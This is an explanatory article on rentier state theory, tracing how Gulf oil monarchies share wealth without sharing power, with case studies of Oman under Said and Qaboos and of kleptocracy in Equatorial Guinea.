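# Rentier states that share wealth but withhold political power

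## What a rentier state is

A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents paid from abroad, usually for oil or gas, and taxes its own people little. The standard examples are the six monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC): Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Oman and Bahrain. Their governments offer citizens schooling, health care, subsidised fuel and a good chance of a state job, but allow them little or no say over who rules. Scholars have argued since 1970 over whether the money explains why citizens have so little say, and if so, how.

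### Rent, and the state that lives on it

Economists use "rent" to mean income from owning something scarce that brings in far more than it costs to produce. Malik (2017), in *Rethinking the Rentier Curse*, defines it in the usual way as "supernormal profits", or what is left after capital, land and labour have earned their ordinary return.

Suppose a barrel of oil sells for $70 and costs $10 to extract and load onto a tanker, including a normal profit for whoever put up the capital. The other $60 is rent, which goes to the oilfield's owner for owning it. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate two features of real oil rents. First, rent rises and falls by a larger percentage than price. If the price halves to $35 and the cost stays at $10, the rent falls by 58 per cent, to $25. Second, the rent available per citizen depends on the size of the population. A government that sells a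 million of these barrels a day at $70 collects $21,900 a year in rent for each citizen if it has a million citizens, but about $550 if it has forty million. Only the first government could afford to put every adult on the payroll.

The phrase "rentier state" is older than the oil states. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, traces it to early twentieth-century writers, including Lenin, who applied it to European countries that lent money to foreign governments. The modern sense comes from Hussein Mahdavy's 1970 essay on Iran, which defined a rentier state as one that receives substantial rents from "foreign individuals, concerns or governments". This definition covers Suez Canal tolls and pipeline fees as well as oil revenue.

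Most later work starts from a narrower definition by Beblawi (1987), an Egyptian economist and future prime minister, in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*. Every economy contains some rent, so Beblawi requires that rent predominate, and concedes that whether it does is a matter of judgement. The rent must also come from abroad, only a few people can be engaged in producing it, and the government must be its main recipient.

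The rent must come from abroad because rent paid by a tenant to a landlord in the same country has to be earned there first, which requires a productive class alongside the rentiers. Rent from abroad can sustain a country with hardly any productive sector. The condition that only a few people generate the rent excludes a country that lives on foreign tourism, where most people work for the income. The last condition, that the government receives the rent, matters most for politics because whoever runs the state also controls how the money is distributed. In the Arab oil states of the 1980s, by Beblawi's figures, oil supplied more than 90 per cent of government revenue and employed 2 or 3 per cent of the workforce.

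As Ross points out, the concept of a rentier state is not limited to oil exporters. A copper exporter could qualify, but a coffee exporter usually could not, because farming employs many people and the money reaches private growers before it reaches the treasury.

Giacomo Luciani, Beblawi's co-editor, similarly distinguished "allocation" states, which hand out money they receive from abroad, from "production" states, which have to tax what their people make. An allocation state's income does not rise when its domestic economy does well. Luciani concluded that such a state needs no economic policy, only "an expenditure policy" (quoted in Gray, *Towards a Theory of ‘Late Rentierism’ in the Arab States*).

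### How the money might keep citizens quiet

These definitions do not refer to democracy. The political claims about rentier states are additional, and they are often conflated in case studies. Ross separated them, which is useful because they give quite different explanations of why people under a rentier government do not demand more power.

The best-known explanation for why rentier states face little pressure to share power is low taxation. Historians argue that subjects in early modern England and France demanded representation when kings tried to raise taxes. Beblawi argues the converse, that a government that takes virtually nothing from its citizens will find them "far less demanding" about taking part in politics. Some case studies support this. Jill Crystal found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less answerable to the merchants, and Laurie Brand found that pressure for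 political representation grew in Jordan when aid and remittances fell in the 1980s. But John Waterbury, in a passage Ross quotes, doubts that taxation ever led to demands for representation in the Middle East. Heavy taxes there produced revolts, especially in the countryside, but the revolts did not turn into demands for democracy. If Waterbury is right, the absence of taxes cannot be holding such demands back.

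Another claim is that state spending keeps citizens quiet by giving them something to lose. A ruler can buy off a few powerful families, or can practice mass co-optation, spending on the whole population to weaken support for the regime's opponents. Kuwait did both. According to Beblawi, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim had the state buy land from notable families in the early 1950s at prices that bore little relation to the market, and the sharing of oil money later grew into a welfare state. Citizens could reasonably expect a government job, and many civil servants came to see their main duty as being in the office during working hours. After an unofficial stock market, the Souk al-Manakh, collapsed in 1982, the government compensated "small" investors, who included those with claims of up to two million dinars, then about $6.75 million.

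Rents can also pay for soldiers and police. On this account, people in oil states want a say in government as much as people elsewhere, but the government has the money to repress them. Theda Skocpol noted that much of Iran's oil income went to the military before 1979, and John Clark found that the Republic of Congo used its oil boom in the 1990s to build up the army and train a special presidential guard. The shah of Iran fell anyway, so military spending does not always keep a ruler in power. Ross adds that oil in a minority region may provoke conflict, and a large army may be a response to that conflict rather than to demands for democracy.

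The remaining claim is that a government with enough money can absorb the groups through which people usually press for political rights, such as a merchant class, a union or an association, or keep them from forming. Gulf law, for example, required foreign companies to sell through local agents, so the great trading families owed their fortunes to a privilege the state had created. Scholars disagree about whether governments weakened such groups on purpose. Kiren Aziz Chaudhry argues that governments in the 1970s deliberately destroyed independent civil institutions. Ruth First, writing on Libya, saw no consistent policy against an independent business class, but found that the state's role in the economy was so large that it left little room for one.

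These explanations could all be true at once, and Ross thinks they may be, but they lead to different predictions. If low taxes keep people out of politics, a new tax should increase political activity even if benefits stay the same. If spending matters, the danger to the government comes when it cuts benefits, whether or not anyone pays tax. If policing keeps the government in power, neither change should make much difference until the police go unpaid. Researchers have since tested the link between oil and autocracy statistically across many countries, but *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013) reviewed that work and found there was still no consensus on the mechanism.

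### The case for neglect

A rival prediction, based on the same premise, is that a ruler who does not need taxes has no reason to spend anything on the population. The treasury's income does not depend on whether people are healthy, educated or productive, because a small workforce, much of it perhaps foreign, produces the oil.

This idea was in the theory from the beginning. Ross's 2013 review credits both Mahdavy and Beblawi with the argument that governments living on external rents become less accountable, and are therefore less likely to use the money to develop the country. That argument is one source of the "resource curse", the claim that resource wealth tends to worsen a country's government, growth or peace. In Luciani's version, the state can do as it likes once it has handed out some minimum. Yet Beblawi described public services in the Gulf as usually adequate, sometimes excellent,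 and free or nearly free.

The theory therefore predicts both lavish spending and neglect by rentier rulers, depending on whether they need the acquiescence of the many. If a discontented public could bring the government down, spending on the public helps protect the ruler's hold on power. If a loyal guard and a few well-paid relatives are enough, that spending is a waste of money, and later theorists have built formal models of when a ruler will reach that conclusion. An observer cannot tell from oil revenue alone which situation a given ruler is in.

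### Sharing wealth and sharing power

Wealth and power therefore need separate measures. Wealth counts as shared when the population at large gets substantial benefits from the rent. Power counts as shared when citizens have voice, meaning a secure power to choose, remove or bind those who rule them. An advisory council that the ruler can ignore does not give citizens voice, and neither does a parliament that the ruler can abolish at will.

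| | Citizens have voice | Citizens lack voice |
|---|---|---|
| **Oil wealth widely shared** | Norway | United Arab Emirates |
| **Oil wealth kept by a few** | No clear case | Equatorial Guinea |

Norway is less of a rentier state than the others. By Ross's figures, its fuel exports equalled about 13 per cent of its economy in 1995, compared with 34 per cent in Saudi Arabia and 46 per cent in Kuwait. Kuwait fits the grid poorly because its citizens elected a parliament with real powers, though the emir could suspend it.

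The blank cell is hard to interpret because there are few oil-rich democracies of any kind. Ross's 2013 review found no country with high oil and gas income that had successfully become democratic since 1960. The cell is probably blank partly because voters would not tolerate rulers who kept the oil money, but there have been few chances to observe such voters. Nigeria may come nearest to filling it, since it holds elections and depends heavily on oil, and much of its population is poor. But Nigeria produces less oil per person than the United States does, so it is difficult to tell whether its government is unwilling to share oil wealth or has little to share.

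### Shared with whom?

In the UAE, wealth is "widely shared" only among citizens, and roughly seven of every eight residents are not citizens. Four of the six Gulf monarchies publish official figures on citizens and non-citizens, which GLMM, a research programme on Gulf labour markets and migration, collects. The 2024 shares below come from its *GCC* population table. Qatar and the UAE publish no breakdown, so their shares are the latest estimates, for 2022, from *National and Foreign Populations in GCC Countries* (De Bel-Air, 2025). Kuwait's share is calculated from the end-of-2025 counts in Times Kuwait's *Kuwait population rises to 5.23 million as expat numbers surge*.

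| Country | Citizens as a share of residents | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Qatar | 12% | 2022 (estimate) |
| United Arab Emirates | 13% | 2022 (estimate) |
| Kuwait | 30% | end of 2025 |
| Bahrain | 47% | 2024 |
| Saudi Arabia | 56% | 2024 |
| Oman | 57% | 2024 |

Citizens are thus a minority in four of the six. Their share of Kuwait's population is probably still falling. According to Arab Times' *Expat boom lifts Kuwait population to 5.31 mln* (2026), the number of foreigners there grew by about 255,000 during 2025 while the number of Kuwaitis fell by about 5,000, and the total population had reached 5.31 million by June 2026.

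Beblawi described nationals and foreigners as two communities living in two economies. Foreigners work for their income, while nationals receive rent, whose privileges "hardly extend to expatriates". The two groups meet through the sponsor, or *kafil*, a citizen who lends his name to a foreigner's business and takes a share of the proceeds. Citizenship literally became an asset. During one Kuwaiti share boom, the government reserved stock in new companies for each citizen, and people who did not want their allotment sold the right to it, using their citizenship certificates as proof.

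Public employment is still the clearest sign of the division. In mid-2026 Kuwaitis made up 14.2 per cent of Kuwait's workers but 74.7 per cent of its public-sector workers, according to Madhyamam's *Indians remain Kuwait’s largest expatriate community as population reaches 5.31 million*. Across the GCC, 83.5 per cent of employed citizens work for the state, according to official statistics reported in Emirates7's *Labour force in GCC countries reaches 31.8 million*.

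Excluding foreigners makes it much cheaper for a government to be generous to its citizens. If the invented country with a million citizens and $21,900 of rent for each of them also had seven million foreign workers, sharing the rent among everyone would give each person about $2,700. The government can afford a comfortable bargain with its citizens because the bargain excludes most of the people who build, clean and staff the country. Foreigners also don't pose the same political problem as citizens, because a government can send them home. De Bel-Air records a 4 per cent drop in the Gulf's foreign population between 2017 and 2018, after deportation campaigns and rises in residency fees.

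The state also decides who is a citizen and can revoke citizenship. The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown* (2026) reported that Kuwait did this in June 2026, in one round of a continuing review. An amendment to the nationality law now divides the remaining citizens into Kuwaitis "by origin" and naturalised Kuwaitis. Only Kuwaitis by origin may vote or stand for parliament, and the descendants of naturalised citizens stay in the lower tier permanently, according to New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate*. A benefit that depends on a status the ruler can revoke is weaker than a right, even when it pays the same amount.

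### Late rentierism, and whether the Gulf has moved on

By the 2000s, there were visible gaps in the rentier state theory of the 1980s. It could not explain why Kuwait had an assertive parliament and the UAE had almost nothing like one, though both depended on oil. Nor could it explain why Gulf governments spent the revenue from the 2003–2008 boom so much better than they had spent that of the 1970s. It also held that rentier governments had no use for an economic policy, which did not fit the government-led development of Dubai.

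Gray (2011), in *A Theory of "Late Rentierism" in the Arab States of the Gulf*, revised the theory of the rentier state. The late rentier state still lives on rent and still refuses to give up power, but its rulers have learned that money does not make them fully independent of society. They learned to plan for bad years from the low oil prices of the mid-1980s to about 2000. Population growth added to the pressure, as the number of Saudis roughly doubled in the three decades after 1980 and oil income per head never returned to its 1970s level. So, in Gray's account, these governments consult more and tolerate weak legislatures. They open themselves to world trade while shielding favoured firms, and they pursue development through companies that the state owns or steers. They also save oil income in sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds.

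This clearly fits the Gulf better, but it also makes the theory harder to test. If a ruler who ignores the public is a rentier, and one who listens to the public is a late rentier, it is hard to say what behaviour would count against the theory. Gray does still make a definite prediction, that responsiveness will stop short of elections that could change who governs. Others would revise the theory more. In *Slick operators*, Moritz uses the experience of Qatar, Bahrain and Oman after the Arab uprisings of 2011 to challenge its assumptions about how rents affect politics.

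The Emirati academic Abdulkhaleq Abdulla wants to retire the rentier state framework. In his 2024 paper *The Gulf Moment and the Making of the Khaleeji State* (*Khaleeji* means "of the Gulf"), he argues that good governance and pragmatism have replaced oil as the drivers of the region's rise. Daoud (2026), an economist at Bloomberg, replied in *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy*. That paper, written in late 2024, addresses the new taxes, the dependence on oil and the sovereign wealth funds in turn.

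Daoud has a much stronger case on taxes. Several Gulf states have introduced a value-added tax and the UAE now taxes corporate profits, but tax revenue in the region came to less than 5 per cent of GDP, compared with about 25 per cent in a typical advanced economy. The Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, presented the new taxes as a way to recover money from foreigners and spend it on citizens, and Kuwait was planning to raise petrol prices for foreigners only. Rulers who present taxes this way seem to worry that taxing citizens could lead to political demands, as the theory suggests.

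The evidence on oil is less decisive than Daoud makes it. Daoud reads the Gulf's rising break-even oil price as a sign of deepening dependence. This is the price at which the region as a whole can pay for its imports and the money that foreign workers send home, and it rose from $47 a barrel in 2016 to $64 in 2024. But it goes up whenever a country imports more, for instance to build new industries, so it can rise while oil's share of the economy shrinks. The break-even price had also fallen in Qatar, Oman and Bahrain. Abdulla, too, claims less than the "post-rentier" label suggests, describing an economy "neither exclusively oil-based nor entirely rentier". Daoud could accept that description and still be right that rent pays for most spending.

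New industries do not necessarily change the pattern either. Petrochemicals, aluminium and cement are prominent examples of diversification in Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE, but Cambridge Blog's *The Carbon Bargain* (2025) points out that they often depend on controlled input prices and state-backed infrastructure, and that they employ few people. Abdulla also counts the region's huge sovereign wealth funds as a sign that it has left rentierism behind, whereas Daoud considers them rentierism's next form. Daoud is right under Beblawi's definition, because the dividends come from abroad, a small staff earns them, and the government receives them. A state could therefore remain a rentier state after it stopped selling oil.

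## Oman: the same oil under two sultans

Oman's government went from neglecting its people to spending on them within months, with the same oilfields and the same ruling family. The country began exporting oil in July 1967 under Sultan Said bin Taimur, who spent most of the government's budget on defence. In July 1970 his son Qaboos replaced him in a British-backed coup and ordered new schools and health facilities within days. In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2023) concluded from British diplomatic records that Qaboos and the British feared a revolution and thought that spending on the population would prevent one. They then tested the idea on data from around the world, hoping to explain why some other oil states, such as Equatorial Guinea, which has similar rents per head, have done so little for their people.

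### Said's budget

In 1968, the first full year of oil exports, Said allocated 75 per cent of the budget to defence, 1.3 per cent to health and 0.8 per cent to education. Two years later Oman had three primary schools, no secondary schools, one hospital and ten kilometres of paved road, according to *‘Without Sultan Qaboos, We Would Be Yemen’* (Phillips and Hunt, 2017).

Said closely fits the theories of rentier neglect. He thought schools were dangerous as well as expensive. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." He also depended on few people for his position. Before the oil came, according to *Oman's Economic Development*, he secured his rule by distributing most of the state's revenue among merchant families and tribal sheikhs. The rest of his ruling coalition, the people whose support he needed to stay in power, was largely British. Phillips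 and Hunt note that Britons held all but one of his ministries and ran his intelligence service.

A kinder reading is that Said was slow rather than unwilling. He inherited a bankrupt state, spent years paying off its debts, and refused to approve any project until he had all the money for it, according to the Qatar Digital Library's *The Financial Troubles of Said bin Taimur*. In 1968 he defended this record in a proclamation, reproduced in *Justification* on 55 FST RAMC, a website named after a British army medical unit. He promised government offices first, then houses for foreign officials, and then "step by step" hospitals, schools and roads. He also warned of "an unavoidable gap" between the arrival of the oil money and any benefit to the public.

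Some of these plans were real. Said listed a port at Matrah among his priorities, and a British calendar of events in Arabian Gulf Digital Archive's *Oman* (1972) records a £17.2 million contract for a deep-water port there in January 1971, only six months after the coup. Qaboos therefore probably inherited much of the preparation. Trexler (2013), in *Collection Spotlight*, points out that Calvin Allen and Lynn Rigsbee also find continuity between father and son in their history of Oman under Qaboos. The 1968 budget dates from within months of the first oil income, which is rather early to judge whether Said was hoarding.

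Said's defence is much weaker on schools. According to British records, the whole country had 750 pupils in June 1970 and 10,000 by the end of that year. If Qaboos could do that in six months, the schools did not have to wait for the offices. Said had also received British money for education and health centres since 1958, but had stalled most of the few projects he began.

### A regional revolt spreads

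The rebellion that worried the British began in 1965 in Dhofar, the southern region where Said lived, when the Dhofar Liberation Front, a leftist and nationalist group, took up arms. Its main grievance was that Oman remained poor while oil enriched its neighbours. A charter that Omani opposition groups helped draft in 1966 demanded that the people benefit from their own resources. Hunger and oppression mattered more to the rank and file than Marxism did.

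In 1968 the group became the Popular Front for the Liberation of the Occupied Arabian Gulf. It was now openly Marxist and aimed to liberate all of Oman and the neighbouring sheikhdoms. For Eibl and Hertog, this turned a regional revolt into a center-seeking threat, which is an organised mass movement that aims to take over the national government rather than secede from it. This classification is open to argument, because the front still did its fighting in Dhofar, and Phillips and Hunt call the rebels secessionists. The theory predicts a clear rise in welfare only when an oil state faces a center-seeking threat, so whether Oman fits it depends on which classification is right.

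The events of 1970 support Eibl and Hertog's argument. A second organisation, the National Democratic Front for the Liberation of Oman and the Arabian Gulf, had formed in 1969 to recruit discontented young Omanis across the country. By the end of that year the British consul-general doubted that Said could last beyond 1971. In June 1970 the new group attacked the armed forces in the north, and Said lost power within weeks. The war in Dhofar had by then lasted five years without toppling him.

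### The coup

Britain had announced in 1968 that it would leave the Gulf, and it did not want to leave a second Marxist state next to South Yemen. Its consul-general, D. C. Carden, had been urging Said to build a larger following before the withdrawal. Carden also suggested dividing the oil revenue into fifths, according to the catalogue entry for *Political development* in the Arabian Gulf Digital Archive.

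By mid-1970 British officials were discussing how to remove Sultan Said. The summary of their file in the Arabian Gulf Digital Archive's *Muscat and Oman* (1970) describes plans for a communications blackout until the royal family had elected Qaboos. According to the summary, Colonel Hugh Oldman, Said's British defence secretary, ordered the commander of the sultan's forces to smooth the succession if the coup succeeded and to help Qaboos depose Said anyway if it failed.

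On 23 July soldiers of the Desert Regiment chased Said through his palace in Salalah. *The Sultan, the Imam and the Question of Oman* (Marriott 2020) recounts that he had four bullet wounds when he signed his abdication and that he spent his last two years at the Dorchester Hotel in London. Phillips and Hunt doubt that Qaboos could have carried out the coup alone, since he had never been to Muscat, the capital, and some of his new subjects may not have known that he existed.

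### Schools and soldiers

Government spending more than doubled, from 20.6 million rials in 1970 to 46 million in 1971, and rose by another 70 per cent in 1972. By then, more than 40 per cent of it went to development, including schools, hospitals and other infrastructure. The number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973, and the number of clinics from 13 to 29. Deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, one of the fastest declines in the world.

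Qaboos was able to pay for this and still increase security spending in absolute terms during a civil war. In 1975 security took 45 per cent of a budget of more than 500 million rials. That is at least 225 million, or nearly three times what the entire government had spent two years earlier, and it left more than 275 million for everything else.

Oil revenue nearly quadrupled after the 1973 oil crisis, and in 1974 Qaboos bought a majority of the national oil company, which eventually raised the state's share of oil profits from half to about 90 per cent. The scale of the later welfare state owes a lot to this windfall. But Qaboos had already decided to spend on the population, and the first 65 new schools were open by 1973.

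He also kept paying the people his father had paid. Phillips and Hunt describe larger payments to tribal sheikhs, government contracts for loyal merchants, and cash for rebels who handed in their weapons. A special department built ports, housing and hospitals in Dhofar. As early as 1970 a British dispatch credited the new civilian government with bringing Dhofaris back to the sultan's side, and by 1976 the rebels had lost. The archives are better evidence of why Qaboos spent the money than of what it achieved. It is hard to say how much welfare contributed to the victory, because he also had a much stronger army, British officers and Iranian troops.

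### Why offer schools and not elections?

Eibl and Hertog assume that a ruler wants above all to stay in power, and to keep as much of the rent as he can without risking that power. When his rule is not under threat, he has the usual reasons to neglect his people, and he may also worry that educated people are harder to govern.

An organised movement with mass support gives a ruler more reason to share wealth, because the ruler could lose everything. Riots usually die down without leaving an organisation behind, and a ruler can pay off palace rivals one by one. But when a movement recruits among the poor for years, the ruler has to win over the people it recruits from.

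A threatened ruler can use repression, but soldiers may refuse to fire or change sides, and a crackdown can turn a small conflict into a large one. He can also hold elections, but those would put his control of the oil money at risk, whereas welfare takes only part of the money and leaves him in charge of the rest. Oil lets him afford it. A ruler without oil who wants to build clinics during an insurgency has to tax his allies or take money from the army, and either could bring him down faster than the rebels would. Eibl and Hertog therefore expect threatened rulers in poor states to rely on repression, and those in oil states to combine it with mass co-optation.

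Qaboos's uncle, Tariq bin Taimur, tried to bring constitutional government to Oman between 1967 and 1970. *The political activity of Sayyid Tariq bin Taimur* (Bait Fadhil, 2023) traces the first attempts at a written constitution to this campaign. Tariq became prime minister after the coup and resigned in December 1971. By then, according to a British dispatch in Arabian Gulf Digital Archive's *Political situation in Oman*, he had realised that there was no chance of making Qaboos a "nice little constitutional monarch". The dispatch describes Qaboos as seeing himself as a benevolent and generous version of his father. Qaboos had the option of sharing power and rejected it, as the theory predicts.

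Separatist revolts should not have the same effect. Separatists usually want self-rule, which better nationwide services do not give them. Governments tend to respond with military force or punish the rebel region by withdrawing services. This part of the argument fits Oman less well, because Qaboos spent heavily in Dhofar itself. A ruler with enough money may also try to buy off a rebel region.

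### The test outside Oman

Oman alone cannot establish a general rule, and comparing it with the other Gulf monarchies helps little, because all of them faced similar movements at some point. Eibl and Hertog therefore used V-Dem, a dataset in which experts score countries' politics year by year. One of its scores, from 0 to 4, measures the activity of "anti-system movements", which have a mass base, work outside normal electoral competition and want to change the political system fundamentally. Eibl and Hertog classed a country as threatened from the first year it scored at least 3, meaning a substantial threat to the regime, and kept it in that group in all later years. They classed leftist, rightist and religious movements as center-seeking, and movements for secession or autonomy as separatist. They defined oil-rich countries as those with oil rents consistently above $500 per head.

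The hard part is estimating what would have happened in a threatened country if the threat had never arisen. Eibl and Hertog used a technique called generalised synthetic control, which rests on this model:

*Y*ᵢₜ = *δ*ᵢₜ*T*ᵢₜ + *x*′ᵢₜ*β* + *λ*′ᵢ*f*ₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

Here *Y* is an outcome such as school enrolment in country *i* and year *t*, and *T* switches from 0 to 1 when the threat begins. The effect of the threat is *δ*, which we want to find. The *x* terms are measured characteristics such as urbanisation and war, *β* is their influence, and *ε* is noise. The *f* terms are hidden trends that many countries share, such as a worldwide rise in schooling, and *λ* is how strongly a given country follows them.

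Eibl and Hertog estimated the shared trends from unthreatened countries only. For each threatened country, they then used at least ten years of data from before the threat to estimate how closely the country followed each trend, and projected what would have happened without the threat. The estimated effect of the threat is the difference between the actual and projected figures. For example, if projected enrolment was 35 per cent and actual enrolment was 50 per cent, the estimated effect would be 15 percentage points.

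The table gives the average effects over the 15 years after a threat began. Asterisks mark results that are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Outcome | Center-seeking, oil-rich | Center-seeking, oil-poor | Separatist, oil-rich | Separatist, oil-poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health equality (0–4 scale) | +0.25* | −0.01 | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| Education equality (0–4 scale) | +0.22* | −0.09 | +0.36* | −0.12* |
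| Primary enrolment (points) | +9.7* | −5.9* | −8.9* | +11.5* |
| Secondary enrolment (points) | +15.0* | −0.5 | +0.4 | −5.5* |
| Threatened countries, depending on outcome | 7–16 | 8–16 | 3–5 | 4–7 |

Only oil-rich countries with center-seeking threats improved on all four measures, as the theory predicts. The 15-point rise in secondary enrolment is large, and secondary schools are expensive enough to seriously test a government's commitment, but the estimate comes from nine threatened countries. The equality scores, which measure how many people lack access to decent basic schooling or health care, rose by a modest quarter of a point on a four-point scale. Eibl and Hertog trust the primary school results least, partly because those results cover the fewest countries and partly because enrolment cannot exceed 100 per cent.

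The evidence that threats lead to more schooling in oil states is fairly good, but the evidence that the threat has to be center-seeking rather than separatist is thin, at least for secondary schools. In oil-rich states, education equality rose more after separatist threats than after center-seeking ones, although only five countries contribute to that figure. Eibl and Hertog also ran a difference-in-differences model, which compares changes in threatened and unthreatened countries and lets the effect vary with the amount of oil. At Oman's level of rent, about $8,000 per head, the model's coefficients imply that a center-seeking threat raises secondary enrolment by about 8 points, roughly half the first estimate, and that a separatist threat raises it by about 9.

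Most of the findings held when Eibl and Hertog left out the Middle East and North Africa, and when they counted only the first country in each region to face a given kind of threat. The result for education equality was less stable. When they separated leftist movements from other center-seeking ones, the pattern held only for the leftists. There were too few of the other movements to be sure, but it would make sense for rulers to answer demands for redistribution with redistribution and other demands in other ways. Repression increased after every kind of threat, with or without oil.

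Threats do not arise at random, and bad government may help cause them. Eibl and Hertog reply that the threatened countries had been following their projections before the threat began, and that any earlier decline in services would make a later improvement harder to detect. This answers part of the worry, but something else, such as rapid growth in the number of young people in cities, could still have produced both the leftist movement and the demand for schools. Eibl and Hertog also did not test whether oil rulers who face no threat provide less than rulers without oil, so the first half of their argument, that neglect is the default, still depends on theory and on cases like Said's.

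### Was it the threat?

Said's reign fits the theory poorly. From 1968 to 1970 he had oil money and faced a center-seeking threat, but he still did not spend on the population. Others at court disagreed with him. His interior minister told British diplomats in August 1968 that Oman needed to develop much faster, and Qaboos complained privately that his father was cut off from the people. Their view became policy only because someone was able to remove the sultan, a step that Eibl and Hertog obscure by writing about "ruling elites". In Oman, the threat led to welfare spending through a coup, and a ruler whom nobody could depose might have kept refusing to spend until the rebels won.

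The people who could depose him were British. Bradshaw and Curtis (2022), in *Persian Gulf coups misrepresented*, describe an unwritten British policy of overthrowing Gulf rulers who broke their treaties, failed to develop their states or refused advice. The Foreign Office orchestrated coups in Sharjah in 1965 and Abu Dhabi in 1966 before it turned to Oman. Omanis may therefore have got schools because Britain insisted on them. Eibl and Hertog respond that Qaboos repeatedly asked for development projects himself, and that British diplomats, who had complained about his father for years, would have complained about him too if he had resisted. Their global results also hold when they exclude governments that relied on foreign support, so the pattern does not depend on a foreign patron, even if Oman had one. Still, the British wanted development largely because they feared revolution, so the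 effect of their influence in Oman is hard to separate from that of the revolutionary threat.

Family rivalry could also explain some of Qaboos's generosity. He had spent 1965 to 1970 secluded in Salalah under his father's control, and he came to power little known in most of the country, with an ambitious uncle as prime minister. A new ruler in that position has reason to seek popular support whether or not he faces rebels. Spending on everyone would also set him apart from his father, a contrast that the official story of a national "renaissance" under Qaboos later emphasized. Eibl and Hertog accept that rivalry may have influenced him. In their global data, though, threats had similar effects on established regimes and on ones that were still forming, so the insecurity of new rulers probably does not fully explain the pattern.

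Another limit is that the results measure access to basic services better than they measure how much of the oil wealth rulers shared. Eibl and Hertog used health and education outcomes because these have the best records across countries and decades, while data on welfare spending are patchy. But a government may build schools to teach obedience, as they acknowledge, and enrolment figures do not separate that motive from generosity. Health and education outcomes also leave out public jobs, subsidies and cash, which make up much of what Gulf citizens receive.

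### Councils without control

Qaboos took over as prime minister in January 1972 and held the post until he died in 2020. He created political institutions slowly and by decree. He appointed a consultative council in 1981 and replaced it in 1991 with the Majlis al-Shura, whose members Omanis gradually gained the right to elect. In 1996 he issued a constitution, the Basic Law, which added an upper chamber whose members he appointed. After protests in 2011 he allowed the assembly to propose and amend laws and the elected chamber to question some ministers.

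None of this gave Omanis a say in government. The assembly could not choose or dismiss the government or the sultan. Qaboos permitted no political parties, and no bill became law without his approval. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, describes him as the only person in Oman with meaningful power. His successor, Haitham bin Tariq, rearranged the powers of the two chambers in 2021 and created the post of crown prince. Al Talei argued in *What Oman's Constitutional Change Means for Omanis* (2021) that real change would require a consultative council with the power to represent citizens.

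### Why the welfare outlasted the rebels

Leftist movements had virtually disappeared from Oman by the late 1970s, but the government kept providing free or cheap services for decades. If the government was spending out of fear of revolution, it is not obvious why the spending continued.

Eibl and Hertog answer that welfare is hard to take back. People organise their lives around it, and each programme's employees and beneficiaries have an interest in defending it. A cut also gives scattered opponents something to unite against, so a ruler may keep paying long after one opposition movement has gone to avoid creating another. Rising oil income made this easier in Oman, since for much of the period Qaboos could afford to add benefits without taking any away.

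The spending did not keep everyone content. Valeri's *Simmering Unrest and Succession Challenges in Oman* (2015) reported mounting frustration and open criticism of the sultan. When Haitham succeeded him in January 2020, public debt was heading towards 70 per cent of GDP and Oman's credit rating had fallen to junk, according to QOSHE's *The Manager-Monarch Who Saved Oman* (2026). Lower oil prices account for much of that, but a government that found borrowing safer than cutting spending would also be expected to build up debt. Cutting is dangerous because citizens might organise again, so a ruler who no longer believed they could do so would have much less reason to keep paying.

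## Equatorial Guinea: oil wealth kept by a ruling circle

Equatorial Guinea, a small Central African country with offshore oil, had about the same resource rents per head as Oman between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000. Yet in 2010 its child mortality was 109 per thousand births, compared with 9 in Oman and an average of 89 in sub-Saharan Africa. According to Eibl and Hertog, the state hardly exists outside the security services, and a small circle around the president, Teodoro Obiang, monopolises the oil money.

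The comparison with Oman is a little unfair to Equatorial Guinea. Equatorial Guinea's oil boom began in the mid-1990s, nearly thirty years after Oman's first exports, and the country started from a worse position, with 263 child deaths per thousand in 1971, far more than Oman had. But Qaboos opened dozens of schools in his first three years, so Obiang had enough time by 2010 to do much more for his country.

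### Where the money went

Most of the public evidence about the Obiang family's finances comes from investigators abroad. *Money Laundering and Foreign Corruption* (2004), a study of Riggs Bank by staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, republished by the human rights organisation Equipo Nizkor, reports that the bank ran more than 60 accounts and certificates of deposit for Equatorial Guinea's government, its officials and their relatives between 1995 and 2004. By 2003 they were together the bank's largest customer, with $400 million to $700 million on deposit at a time.

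The payments to individuals are better evidence of theft than the size of these deposits, which proves little because a government can keep its revenue in an American bank without stealing it. *Report rails on Riggs* (Smith, 2004) reported the investigators' finding that American oil companies, including Amerada Hess, ExxonMobil and Marathon, had used the bank to pay hundreds of millions of dollars to the president's relatives. Global Witness, an anti-corruption group, noted that Riggs had also helped buy luxury homes for Obiang and his brother Armengol, whom State Department reports named as a torturer.

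ExxonMobil replied that it opposed corruption, and a Marathon executive promised that the company would strictly follow American law. Equatorial Guinea's government denied that the president had used an account at Riggs for fraud, according to the Mail & Guardian's *E Guinea stung by US bank fraud claims* (2004). Regulators had fined the bank $25 million in May 2004, partly for failing to report suspicious transactions. VOA's *US Congress Pressed to Tighten Anti-Corruption Laws in Wake of Equatorial Guinea* (2004) went further than the Senate investigators. It described a bank that helped officials steal hundreds of millions, whereas the Senate staff wrote that Riggs had ignored evidence "suggesting" corruption.

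In October 2017 a Paris court convicted Obiang's son Teodorín, the vice president, of laundering the proceeds of corruption and embezzlement. The conviction became final in July 2021, leaving him with a suspended three-year prison sentence and a €30 million fine. He also lost a mansion on the Avenue Foch. A human rights association, APDHE, had less success with the case it filed against Equatorial Guinea at the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights in October 2007. Nearly two years later, the parties were still arguing over whether APDHE had standing to sue, according to a list of documents that the Open Society Justice Initiative (2010) attached to a separate request for an investigation.

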